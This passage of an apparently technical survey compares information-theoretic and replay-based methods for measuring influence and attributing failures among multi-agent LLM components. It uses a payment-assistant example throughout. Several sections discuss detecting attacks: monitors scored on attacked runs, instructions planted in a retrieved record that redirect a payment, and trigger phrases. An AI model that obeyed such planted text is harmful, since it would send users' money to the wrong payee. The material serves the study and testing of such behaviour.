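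However, mutual information has no direction and does not distinguish influence from a common cause. The illnesses of the two actors who eat at the same restaurants have about 0.058 bits of mutual information, although neither actor makes the other ill. Mutual information also misses the exclusive-or, since an observer who knows only the draft's currency learns nothing about the verdict. The conditional form, I(X; Y | Z), measures how much information X adds about Y for someone who already knows Z. For an observer who knows the record, the draft's currency provides the full 1 bit about the verdict.

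Influence is harder to measure in practice when the messages are text, because two drafts are almost never identical. In a log of 1,000 different drafts, each draft has exactly one verdict, so a naive count would make the draft appear to determine the verdict even if the reviewer chose at random. The analyst first has to reduce each message to a category or a short list of numbers. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) lists this choice of representation among the obstacles to using information measures on groups of language-model agents, along with estimation in many dimensions and the amount of computation that long conversations require.

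### Transfer entropy

When components exchange a series of messages, timing gives some evidence of direction. Transfer entropy is the information that X's past provides about Y's next output beyond what Y's own past already provides:

T(X → Y) = I(Y_t ; X_{t−1}, …, X_{t−k} | Y_{t−1}, …, Y_{t−l})

The lags k and l set how much of each history counts.

Transfer entropy from X to Y can miss a causal influence because it conditions on Y's past. Suppose a planner and a reviewer each repeat the other's previous answer, and both start with yes or both start with no, with equal probability. The reviewer's last answer then predicts its next one perfectly, so the planner's history adds no information. Transfer entropy is 0 in both directions, even though forcing the planner to change its answer would change the reviewer's answer on the next turn.

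Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, took this example from Ay and Polani and acknowledged that it is somewhat unfair. No amount of watching could distinguish perfect copying from two components that ignore each other and follow their own pasts. They therefore added a probability ε that each copy is wrong, which makes the two cases distinguishable. Writing H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) for the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p, they found

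T = H(2ε(1−ε)) − H(ε)

whereas the information that the reviewer's answer shares with the planner's previous answer is 1 − H(ε). At an error rate of 1%, transfer entropy is 0.06 bits and the shared information is 0.92 bits. At 10%, transfer entropy rises to 0.21 bits while the shared information falls to 0.53. Over this range, transfer entropy increases as the influence gets weaker.

### Transfer entropy between language-model agents

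Researchers have nevertheless adapted transfer entropy to text, because it needs only a record of the conversation. One approach trains a neural network to estimate transfer entropy from samples. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) describes several such estimators, including TREET, which treats the task as next-step prediction by a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

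*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses a language model's probabilities to measure influence between speakers. The model scores a speaker's next message twice, once with access to everything said before and once with its attention to the other speaker's messages blocked. The average difference in log-probability is called semantic transfer entropy. In 300 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, transfer from the persuader averaged 1.70 bits per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 0.05 in the other direction. In 3,000 artificial conversations written by GPT-5-nano, speakers instructed to be open-minded produced slightly more transfer than rigid ones (0.52 bits versus 0.46).

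A high score does not mean that persuasion worked. In the charity conversations, personal stories were associated with lower transfer, and the paper's explanation is that a story about oneself does little to predict the listener's next words. Blocking attention also intervenes only on the scoring model and does not change what the listener read. Goodall and colleagues accept a causal interpretation only if the pattern of conversation is stable over time, no hidden factor drives both speakers, and the model's probabilities are accurate. Components that share a base model and a task prompt probably violate the condition on hidden factors.

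*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) estimates a similar quantity while a team of agents is running. Its monitor turns each event into a short vector and keeps a running average of each agent's past behaviour. It scores how strongly one agent's activity depends on the part of another's behaviour that this average does not explain. The monitor keeps separate scores for messages, shared memory, tools and signs of execution such as delays and errors. It adds less than 1% to the running time.

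The monitor was tested on 2,908 runs, some under attack, and influence measures were compared by the chance that an attacked run would score higher than a normal one. That chance was 0.748 when the monitor used only the similarity of the agents' vectors, 0.797 with mutual information, and 0.908 with conditional transfer entropy. Conditional transfer entropy takes account of each agent's history, which clearly helps to detect attacks. The paper uses "causal influence" to mean predictive dependence, with no interventions during the run, so the scores do not establish what caused what. An instruction that reached two agents on the same turn could still make one appear to influence the other.

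The usual significance test shuffles one component's history many times and checks whether the real score exceeds the scores from the shuffled histories. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this test fails when behaviour drifts, as it does while agents are learning.

### Information flow under intervention

Ay and Polani's information flow replaces observed probabilities with the probabilities that follow an intervention:

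I(X → Y) = Σ P(x) P(y | do(x)) log [ P(y | do(x)) / Σ_{x′} P(x′) P(y | do(x′)) ]

The sum runs over all values of x and y. The result is the mutual information that X and Y would have if an experimenter chose X at random, with its usual frequencies, regardless of what normally determines it. For the two actors it is 0, because making one ill does not change the other's risk. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues proved that it equals ordinary mutual information in a model whose underlying causes are independent, so in that case it can be estimated from logs alone.

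A second version, I(X → Y | do(Z)), also sets other variables, Z, by intervention. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) recommends transfer entropy for studying prediction and information flow for studying cause. It adds that measuring direct flow requires setting enough of the other sources to block every indirect route. *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a 2019 information-theoretic paper that shares its main title with Pearl's, accordingly treats I(X → Y) as a total effect and I(X → Y | do(Z)) as a controlled direct effect. It also notes that information flow has no counterpart to Pearl's indirect effect.

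Neither version adequately measures the draft's influence on a reviewer that checks the draft against the record. Suppose the planner copies the currency from the record and gets it right 99% of the time. If the analyst intervenes only on the draft, the flow to the verdict is 0, for the same reason as in the exclusive-or example. If the analyst also sets the record, the draft's currency hardly varies, and the flow is H(0.01), or about 0.08 bits. This flow shrinks towards 0 as the planner copies more accurately, even though the reviewer still reads the draft on every payment and would reject any draft whose currency did not match.

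*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) objects more generally that an intervention disturbs the system and may not reveal how much information flows when nobody intervenes. The objection is partly valid for software too, because a tester may feed a component combinations of inputs that it would never receive in use.

### Cutting an arrow

Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of an arrow by the damage done by cutting it. They treat the arrow from X to Y as a wire. After cutting the wire, they feed Y's end with values of X drawn at random, in their usual proportions but with no connection to the current case. If Z stands for Y's other direct causes, the strength of the arrow is

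C(X → Y) = Σ P(x, y, z) log [ P(y | x, z) / Σ_{x′} P(y | x′, z) P(x′) ]

The numerator is the probability of the actual output when the wire is intact, and the denominator is its probability when the wire is cut. In information theory, this average is called the relative entropy between the two distributions.

In the exclusive-or example, the two currencies determine the reviewer's verdict. After the cut, the reviewer compares the record with a random currency, so each verdict has probability 1/2. The strength is therefore log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit. It is still 1 bit when the planner copies the currency from the record, however accurately, because the random currency the reviewer receives after the cut doesn't depend on the record.

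Janzing and colleagues prove that this measure meets five conditions that they consider natural for a measure of strength:

1. If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without those arrows is still compatible with the data.
2. If X causes Y and there are no other variables, the strength of the arrow is the mutual information between them.
3. The strength of an arrow into Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how often those causes take each combination of values. What happens further upstream or downstream is irrelevant.
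4. The strength of the arrow from X to Y is at least the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Y's other direct causes.
5. If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in the set.

The average causal effect violates the condition on removing arrows in the exclusive-or example. Transfer entropy assigns 0 bits to perfect copying, but the conditions require 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues do not claim that every reasonable measure must meet all five conditions, and they expect the right measure to depend on its purpose.

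An analyst can compute the strength from logs alone if the causal graph is correct, there is no hidden common cause, and the logs contain all the relevant combinations of inputs. If the planner always copies correctly, the logs contain no mismatched drafts, so the last condition fails. An analyst with access to the reviewer can create the missing cases by shuffling drafts among payments, then rerun the reviewer and compare its verdicts with the originals.

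Most of the influence this test finds will be normal coupling. For example, a draft shuffled in from another payment names the wrong payee, so a good reviewer should reject it. To measure the influence of tone, the analyst has to keep each payment's substance in place and shuffle only the tone, which again requires separating tone from substance.

The strengths of individual arrows also do not simply add up to their combined strength. Suppose three retrievers each return the same yes-or-no answer, correct every time, and the planner follows the majority. Cutting one arrow replaces that retriever's answer with a random one, but the other two still outvote it, so each arrow has strength 0. Two arrows together have strength log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits, because both random answers are wrong a quarter of the time. All three together have strength 1 bit. Leave-one-out scores, which remove a single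 input at a time, can miss the same kind of shared influence. Shapley values avoid this by averaging over combinations. The total strength can also exceed the amount of information sent, as when a planner sends one bit to ten reviewers who all copy it and the total is 10 bits.

*Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a simpler cut to teams of language-model agents. The method blocks one agent's message to another, reruns the team with everything else fixed, and subtracts the new task score from the original. A positive difference means the message helped. This is practical, but the difference misses any influence that leaves the task score unchanged, so the method adds a second signal for changes in meaning. A missing message is also an unusual input. A reviewer may reject a draft simply because it is empty, whereas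 a random draft at least looks like something the planner would send.

### Actual and potential influence

Suppose a reviewer approves a payment only when the message contains a certain phrase, which occurs once in 1,000 messages. The phrase completely determines the verdict, but the mutual information between them is only H(0.001), or about 0.011 bits, because the verdict is nearly always the same. Information flow and arrow strength are just as low because both draw the input at its usual frequency.

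Channel capacity measures what the input could do if someone chose it deliberately. It is the largest mutual information that any distribution Q of inputs can produce, with the reviewer's response to each input unchanged:

capacity = max over Q of I_Q(X; Y)

For this reviewer, mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the messages include the phrase. That is nearly 90 times its value in ordinary use. The average causal effect of the phrase is also at its maximum, 1, because this measure does not weight inputs by how often they occur.

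Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information to capacity because it reflects changes that occur often, and because sparse data give poor estimates of the effects of rare inputs. Those are good reasons when describing ordinary operation, but a security analysis should prefer capacity, because an attacker who learns a rare trigger phrase can put it in every message. A monitor that ranked influences by mutual information would place the phrase's influence near the bottom until the attack began.

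Potential influence is much harder to measure. A log of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of not containing the phrase. If the tester knows or suspects the phrase, adding it to 10 of 20 otherwise similar messages would reveal the effect, but if the phrase is unknown, there are far too many possible inputs to search. A finite set of test messages can put a lower bound on the capacity but can't show that it is small.

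A high capacity is evidence of undue influence only if the tester restricts the inputs to messages that differ in something the reviewer should ignore, such as a phrase with no bearing on the payment. Without that restriction, even a careful reviewer that always approves a sound draft and always rejects a bad one has a capacity of 1 bit.

The same distinction applies to agents that act on an environment. Empowerment is the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what it later observes. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the agent's actions and a later state, given the current state, when the agent behaves as it normally does. They train networks to score how well a later description of the environment fits the current one, with and without knowledge of the agent's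 action, and average the difference in scores. In two text-based puzzles simple enough for exact calculation, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. The method also worked when descriptions worded the same state in different ways, which caused large errors in simple counting. Because it measures actual influence, however, the estimate would not include the effect of a drastic action that an agent could take but never has.

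### Following one message through a network

An analyst may instead want to know where information about one particular thing travels. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover developed M-information flow for this purpose, where M is the message being traced, such as the payee named in the record. The measure applies to the parts of a neural network and uses the network's activations, the intermediate numbers its neurons compute while processing an input.

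A neuron can help to carry a message without revealing anything about it alone. If one neuron holds a random bit R and another holds the exclusive-or of M and R, neither is informative, but together they determine M. The definition therefore also considers what a neuron V adds to any set S of other neurons in its layer:

F_M(V) = max over S of I(M; V | S)

An outgoing connection with weight w, the number by which the network multiplies the signal, has a flow of |w| × F_M(V).

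*Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) estimates these quantities by training a classifier to predict M from the activations. If M is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the classifier is right with probability a, the activations contain at least 1 − H(a) bits about M. For example, an accuracy of 90% implies at least 0.53 bits. The search over sets S is feasible only in small networks, because a neuron has 32 possible sets of neighbours in a layer of six but 2^999 in a layer of 1,000.

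M-information flow is measured from observation alone, so it may not predict the effect of an intervention. In one counterexample, a neuron holds a great deal of information about M, but all its outgoing weights are zero, so removing it changes nothing. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that language-model agents raise the same problem, because a classifier may extract information from a model's activations that the model does not use. The paper's remedy is to remove that information and regenerate the agents' later moves, since one changed action alters the history on which every later decision is based.

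The other counterexample is a gate. A neuron receives M, which is 0 or 1, and a second signal W that is independent of M. It outputs their sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. When W is 0, M passes through. When W is below −1, the output is always 0. W carries no information about M, but removing W would let M pass through every time, which changes how the output depends on M. In the payment assistant, a setting that determines whether the reviewer receives the record could work this way, since it controls whether the payee can affect the verdict without carrying any information about the payee.

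### Does observed flow predict the effect of intervening?

Venkatesh and colleagues tested the measure on networks trained with biased data. They tracked two messages, the correct answer and a protected attribute such as sex, and then pruned connections by setting their weights to zero. They used an artificial dataset, US census records for predicting income, and images of handwritten digits in which the protected attribute was whether the digit was odd or even. They repeated each analysis on 100 networks with different random starting weights.

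When connections were pruned one at a time, removing those with more information flow about the protected attribute tended to reduce bias more, and removing those with more information flow about the correct answer tended to reduce accuracy more. The trend was clear in the small networks, which had one hidden layer of three neurons, but a straight line explained only a modest part of the variation. In the digit network, with five hidden layers of six neurons, the fit was very poor and the correlations were low, possibly because a single connection matters little in a network of that size.

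A separate test gradually weakened the parts with the highest ratio of information flow about the protected attribute to flow about the correct answer. On the artificial data, this pruning reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points on average and accuracy by 2 points. Choosing parts by the opposite ratio lowered accuracy and raised bias, so the improvement depended on which parts were pruned. The digit network showed a similar pattern but needed more pruning.

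Observed flow is therefore a reasonable way to choose where to intervene first, but a poor substitute for intervening. It was already unreliable for single connections in a network with 30 hidden neurons, far fewer than the millions in language models.

### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on the question and on whether the analyst can rerun the components or has only their logs.

| Question | Measure | Data needed |
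|---|---|---|
| Does changing this input shift the approval rate? | Average causal effect | Runs with the input set to each value; separate results for each value of any input the reviewer compares it with |
| Do these two outputs vary together, for whatever reason? | Mutual information | Logs, with messages reduced to categories or short vectors |
| Does one component's past help to predict another's next message? | Transfer entropy | Logs in time order from a period of stable behaviour |
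| How much would the output depend on this input if an experimenter chose it? | Information flow | Interventions on the input, and on other causes if the question is about a direct effect |
| How much does the output depend on this connection in ordinary use? | Arrow strength | The causal graph, logs of all the receiver's inputs, and usually reruns with shuffled inputs |
| What could someone achieve by choosing this input? | Channel capacity | Deliberately chosen test inputs, including rare ones |
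| Where in a network is information about a particular fact? | M-information flow | Activations from many inputs for which the fact is known |

For the payment assistant, transfer entropy takes little enough compute to run on every conversation and can pick out pairs of components for closer study. A low score does not rule out influence, because faithful copying also produces one. For the pairs under study, the average causal effect of a specific feature, such as tone, is the easiest result to interpret. If that effect is near zero, shuffling the feature among payments and measuring the arrow's strength will show whether opposite effects are cancelling out. Suspected triggers need separate tests in which the tester chooses how often they appear, because measures based on ordinary traffic give them little weight.

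## Changing one component's output and replaying the run

A replay runs a recorded episode again from a chosen point, usually with one thing changed. It is the most direct way to intervene on a component. For example, an investigator can swap the retriever's record and see whether the payee changes. But a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so a single rerun proves little. Changing one step also alters the steps after it, so it is hard to tell which step was responsible.

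### From one recorded run to a distribution of outcomes

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes open-source software that replays failed agent runs. It first records the run as a series of states, actions and tool results:

τ = [s_0, (a_1, o_1), (a_2, o_2), …, (a_n, o_n), y]

The state s_k contains everything the agent could see when it made a decision, including its instructions, the tool descriptions and the message history. The action a_k is the model's choice, and o_k is the result the tool returned. The analyst supplies a function that computes the outcome y, a score between 0 and 1. For the payment assistant, y could be 1 if the money went to the wrong payee and 0 otherwise.

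The analyst then picks a step and applies one of five interventions:

- **Resample:** the same model chooses again from the same state.
- **Action:** the analyst forces a particular action, such as a draft that names the right payee.
- **Observation:** the analyst replaces a tool result, such as the retriever's record.
- **Context:** the analyst edits the message history that the model sees at that step.
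- **Policy:** a different model takes over from that step onwards.

The agent makes every later decision afresh. Because those decisions vary, the software does many reruns and compares their rate of bad outcomes with the original run. It gives confidence intervals for the rate and the difference. For example, if the agent pays the wrong person in 6 of 20 reruns, the rate is 30%, but the 95% Wilson interval (a standard interval for proportions that works in small samples) runs from 15% to 52%.

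Shah uses resampling to search for the responsible step. Resampling changes only the random draw of the model's output, so it measures whether the outcome depended on a choice that could have gone another way. It misses errors the model makes every time. Suppose an instruction planted in the record always causes the planner to redirect the payment. Resampling the planner's choice then produces the same wrong payee in every rerun, and the measured effect is 0. Replacing the record would reveal the influence. Replacing an observation or an action is therefore more useful than resampling for detecting undue influence, although the analyst has to choose the replacement.

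### Locating the responsible step

Suppose the planner searches for the roofer's record, chooses a payee and then writes a memo for the transfer. In the recorded run it chose the wrong payee, and it would do so in 30% of fresh attempts regardless of how it worded the search. Resampling the choice of payee lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 100% to 30%. Resampling the search lowers it by the same amount, because the rerun also redraws every later step, including the choice of payee. The size of the effect therefore doesn't distinguish the irrelevant search from the decisive choice. Resampling the memo leaves the rate at 100%, because the payee has already been chosen.

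Shah resolves this with a point-of-commitment rule, which assigns responsibility to the latest step whose effect has an interval that excludes zero. In this example, that is the choice of payee. The rule also found the right step in a synthetic three-step test where the middle step determined the outcome.

The rule finds the last point at which a fresh decision could still have saved the run, but the fault may have begun earlier. If a reviewer approves 60% of drafts that name the wrong payee, resampling its verdict rescues 40% of the reruns, so the rule picks the reviewer even though the planner introduced the error. The rule's choice is useful for deciding where to add a safeguard, but misleading as an account of which component influenced the payee. It also depends on the number of reruns. Even if all 20 reruns fail, the Wilson interval includes rescue rates up to 16%, so the software could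 miss a later step with a small effect.

### Dividing credit between two faults

Some failures need two faults. Suppose a payment goes wrong only if the planner misreads the invoice and the reviewer also skips its check. Both faults happened in the recorded run, and each happens independently in 30% of fresh attempts. Resampling the reviewer while keeping the planner's misreading lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. Resampling the planner also resamples the reviewer, which lowers the rate to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. The two effects sum to 1.61, although the failure rate cannot fall by more than 1. The point-of-commitment rule would select only the reviewer.

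Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the credit instead. Let v(S) be the failure rate when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws the others. Each step's Shapley value is its average contribution to v over every order in which the steps could be fixed. With two steps there are only two orders, and each step receives

φ = ½[(v(one step) − v(neither)) + (v(both) − v(one step))] = ½[(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455

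The values sum to 0.91, which is the total effect of fixing both steps. Shah tested the method on a synthetic failure of this kind with a third, irrelevant step. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two faults and about 0 for the third step. Their sum was 0.909, compared with an exact value of 0.91.

The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of steps, so the software samples orders at random within a fixed budget. It also reruns a combination each time it comes up. Reusing a stored value would save compute, but it would hide the agent's randomness and make the intervals too narrow.

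Both tests used artificial models whose causal structure Shah had designed. This is a sensible first check, because nobody knows the true cause of most real failures, but it doesn't show how accurate the method is on real agents.

### Holding tool outputs fixed

Replaying every step after a change measures the change's total effect. If a corrected draft leads the planner to look up a different account, the new lookup may affect the verdict as much as the draft does. *EDGE* isolates the direct effect by holding tool outputs fixed.

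The method's purpose is to find out which types of error lead to which others. It starts with failed runs in which annotators have marked every error. It proposes an arrow from error type A to error type B if A usually comes first and B is more common in runs that contain A, and then prunes arrows that add little to the graph's fit. To test a remaining arrow, it removes A, reruns the later reasoning and has a model judge whether B is still there. The estimated effect is

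Δ(A → B) = average of (X_B − X_B^cf)

where X_B is 1 if the original run contained B, and X_B^cf is 1 if the rerun does. Because the comparison is with the original run, it also counts any B that would have disappeared by chance in a fresh attempt. A control group of reruns with no edit would separate the two.

The researchers then gave the graph to language models as a guide for finding errors. On a set of question-answering runs, GPT-oss-120B's F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, rose from 25.8 to 37.2. Its score for finding both the type and the location of an error rose from 4.6 to 9.5, which is still very low. On a second benchmark, MAST, Mistral-Small improved by only 0.6 points, and the average for a group of Qwen models fell by 0.5.

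These results show that the graph is a useful guide, but they are weak evidence that its arrows are causal. The version given to the models included arrows supported only by correlation, and *EDGE* built the graph from all the annotated runs, including those used to test it.

Holding tool outputs fixed can also create situations that would never occur. If the corrected planner searches for "Alice Roofing" and the replay returns the recorded result for "Alan Roofing", the planner may react to the mismatch. An analyst can avoid this mismatch with an edit that leaves the tool calls the same, such as changing only how the planner describes a record to the reviewer.

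### Testing whether a replacement rescues the run

*CausalFlow* scores a step by whether some replacement for it would have turned failure into success. A language model receives the step, its context and feedback on the failure, and proposes three small corrections. The Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if at least one of them rescues the run and 0 otherwise:

CRS(s_i) = max over k of 1[the run succeeds when s_i^(k) replaces s_i]

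If several corrections work, the method keeps the smallest edit. Two further model calls then criticise the attribution.

The researchers applied the method to school mathematics, Python programming, difficult web-search questions and medical browsing. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The repair rate was highest in mathematics (52.4%), where a failure often comes from a single miscalculation. It was lowest on the web-search questions (21.9%), where many failed runs lacked information that no small edit could supply.

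*CausalFlow* executed its reruns only on the programming benchmark, where it repaired 201 of 488 failures. On the other three benchmarks, a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, so 354 of the 555 repairs are based on predictions. Programming is also the only benchmark where simpler methods repaired more failures than *CausalFlow*. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, repaired 80.3% of failed programs, compared with 41.2% for *CausalFlow*. However, Self-Refine made larger edits, which give less information about where the fault was.

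A step can also score 1 without having caused the failure. If an unedited rerun would succeed 30% of the time by luck, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three reruns will succeed. A correction to the last step can also rescue a run by stating the right answer, wherever the mistake began. The score therefore shows that the failure could be fixed at that step. To show that the step caused the failure, an analyst would need to compare the success rate after a correction with the rate after an unedited rerun from the same point.

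### Judging from the transcript

Replays take a lot of compute, so many researchers instead have a language model read the log and name the faulty step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested this on Who&When, a dataset of failures from 127 multi-agent systems in which annotators had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that accuracy fell sharply as runs got longer, from an average of about 15% on runs of 10 steps to nearly 0% on runs approaching 100.

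Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted five models from the GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus families. The models identified the right step in 43% to 52% of the dataset's shorter runs, which average 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of the longer ones, which average 29. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, reached 52.7% on both groups combined. Their method maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces suspected errors through that map.

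The highest figures come from a successor dataset, *Who&When Pro* (2026), which contains 12,326 failed runs. Its designers made each one by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly, injecting an error and recording the failure that followed, so they knew where the fault was without relying on annotators. On 300 of the text runs, Deng and colleagues correctly identified the faulty step 80.3% of the time.

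Injected errors seem easier to find than natural ones, so 80% overstates how well these methods would work on ordinary failures. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) tested one method on both kinds of error in Magentic-One, a team of agents. It found 80.9% of the injected errors but only 31.0% of the natural ones, although differences in run length may explain part of the gap. They also had to remove information that gave the answer away, because in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs the injected step was the only event that didn't match the system's own progress record. *CatchBench* (2026) excludes the dataset, partly because several injected failures can share the same beginning and so can't count as independent tests.

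A rule that ignores the content of a run can still score highly at identifying the step where it failed. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied customer-service agent failures that raised no error message in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. A rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, mostly because the agents had given up and the labels marked the point where they stopped. The researchers then used replay to look for an action that had made success impossible. After each change the agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the intended result. Only 66 of 596 failures contained such an action, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule that ignores content. By that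 standard, several published methods still have a clear advantage on other datasets.

### Comparing transcript labels with replays

Replay can also test whether the step a judge names is the one where the run was lost. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for 47 failed runs of a software-repair agent. They restarted the agent from successive points in each run, about 331 times per run, and estimated

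V(h_t) = the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from step t

A large drop in V marks the step where the agent lost most of its chance of success. Four leading judge models gave 188 answers about these runs, and only 7 named that step. The probability of success did not drop at all at 66% of the steps the judges named. Across two agents, choosing restart points from the measured probabilities raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, whereas restarting at the step a judge named reduced it by 0.03 to 0.08.

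However, a step where V stays level may still contain a mistake. If the agent makes the same mistake on every attempt, the earlier values of V already reflect it, so V doesn't change when the mistake occurs. For example, if a planner always followed instructions in the record, V would stay level at the step where the planner redirects the payment. V is a good guide to when an agent should start again, but an analyst still has to replace the suspect input to find undue influence.

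A judge that reads the log correctly could also disagree with a correct replay because the two define the responsible step differently. Who&When labels the earliest error whose correction would have led to success, while the point-of-commitment rule selects the latest step that could have changed the outcome. In the failure that required both a misread invoice and a skipped check, the planner is responsible under the first definition and the reviewer under the second, while Shapley values divide the credit equally between them.

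One compromise is to use replays to train a judge. *AgenTracer* (2026) labels failed runs through replay and fault injection, then trains a small model on those labels. On Who&When, this model outperformed much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18%. A system could use such a model to screen every run and replay only the suspicious ones. Wang and colleagues instead avoid reruns by having a model simulate how a corrected run would end. This takes fewer resources than executing the run, but it depends on the same kind of judgement that transcript readers already get wrong.

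### Checking that the replay matches the original

A replay can also mislead if it starts from a different state than the original run. Shen and colleagues re-executed each recorded command and compared the result with the log. They could reconstruct 70 of 94 runs and discarded the others, which printed values that changed from one execution to the next. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank replay as the strongest evidence of what an event contributed, above tracing information and above indirect signs of progress. But they warn that a text log cannot restore hidden state, undo irreversible operations or account for outside services that have changed. A replay of the payment assistant, for example, must use a simulated bank with the account records as they stood on the day of the original run.

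A replay may differ from the original run even when it starts from an exact copy of the saved data. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved snapshots at 24 points in an agent benchmark whose tools fail at random. They used a fixed program in place of a language model, so that any difference had to come from the restoration. The restored snapshots were identical to the originals byte for byte, but the replay differed from the live run for 9 of the 24 snapshots when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

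The missing information was the position in the random stream, the sequence of computer-generated numbers that decided when a tool would fail. The live run was partway through the sequence, but each restored copy started again from the beginning. Once the researchers saved and restored the position too, every replay matched the live run at both failure rates.

Two common checks would have missed this problem. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with each other in all 24 states, because they all started the random stream at the same wrong place. The final grade was also the same for the live run and the replays in every case, so the mismatch did not change any outcome in this experiment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether it would change the behaviour of an agent run by a language model.

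How closely a replay has to match the original run depends on the comparison. An analyst needs exact replay, including the same random numbers, to find out what would have happened in one particular run, but comparing average rates only requires replays whose outcomes follow the same distribution as the live system's. Exact replay may be impossible with models hosted by a provider, because their outputs can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Shah found that a local model with a fixed seed, running one request at a time, replayed exactly.

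Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers publish a "replay certificate", the measured rate of agreement between live runs and unedited replays. They point out that Shah recommends measuring this rate but gives no number, and that neither *CausalFlow* nor the other replay methods they reviewed provide one.

### Changing what a component is told about the past

Once a replay can restore the state of a run, an analyst can change the history the agent sees while leaving the rest of the world alone. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four classes of change:

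- **Healed history:** the analyst corrects an earlier error in the messages the agent sees.
- **Provenance swap:** the text stays identical, but the history attributes it to a different source, such as the user, a tool, another agent or the model itself.
- **Placebo history:** neutral or idealised text of the same length replaces the original, which tests whether length alone explains the behaviour.
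- **Counterfactual injection:** the analyst inserts an error, an outdated value or a summary that was not there before.

The provenance swap tests whether a component respects permissions. If the sentence "Alice's payments now go to Northside Roofing" appears in the user's message, the planner should change the payee, but if it appears in the retriever's record, the planner should leave the payee alone or check with the user. An analyst can run both versions many times and compare how often the payee changes. Equal rates would mean that the planner ignores the source. A higher rate for the user's message would show that the source matters, but the rate for the record must also be close to zero, because the record has no authority over the payee.

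There is already evidence that the attributed source of a claim can greatly affect whether a model corrects it. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp review, researchers took wrong claims from models' own reasoning on mathematics and logic problems and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which the models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. A reviewer might therefore miss an error presented as its own earlier conclusion but catch the same error in the planner's draft.

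Replaying a run with a healed history, in which an earlier mistake has been corrected, measures the direct effect of what the agent is shown while leaving the current state of the world unchanged. If the planner's mistake has already created a pending transfer, the healed history will contradict the bank's records, and the agent may respond to the contradiction. To measure the mistake's total effect, the analyst has to restore the run to a point before the mistake, or correct the history and the bank's records together.

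### The framing test

The same approach can test whether the planner's wording sways the reviewer, by varying the wording while keeping the facts the same. *Detecting Influence* recommends using cases with clear correct answers for this framing test.

For the payment assistant, a tester could start with invoices that the reviewer should reject, such as ones that request more than the amount due. The neutral draft lists the payee, the amounts and the supporting documents. The leading draft contains the same facts but introduces them as "a straightforward payment that should go through today". The tester measures how often the reviewer wrongly approves an invoice with each draft. The tester also needs a set of valid invoices, because otherwise a reviewer that rejects everything with leading wording would appear to be resistant to it.

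The tester should check every pair of drafts for differences in substance, since a rewrite can easily drop a qualification. It also helps to run the neutral draft more than once to see how often the reviewer's conclusion changes under the same framing. *Detecting Influence* suggests a broader test, in which the tester changes the first component's prompt, model or level of randomness. This can show that the planner influences the reviewer, but not whether the influence comes from evidence or wording.

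### How many replays are needed

The number of replays depends on the size of the effect. To detect a rise in wrong approvals from p₁ to p₂, the number needed in each arm (neutral or leading) is approximately

n = [z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For a two-sided test at 5% significance, z_α is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, z_β is 0.84. A rise from 10% to 20% then requires about 200 replays per arm.

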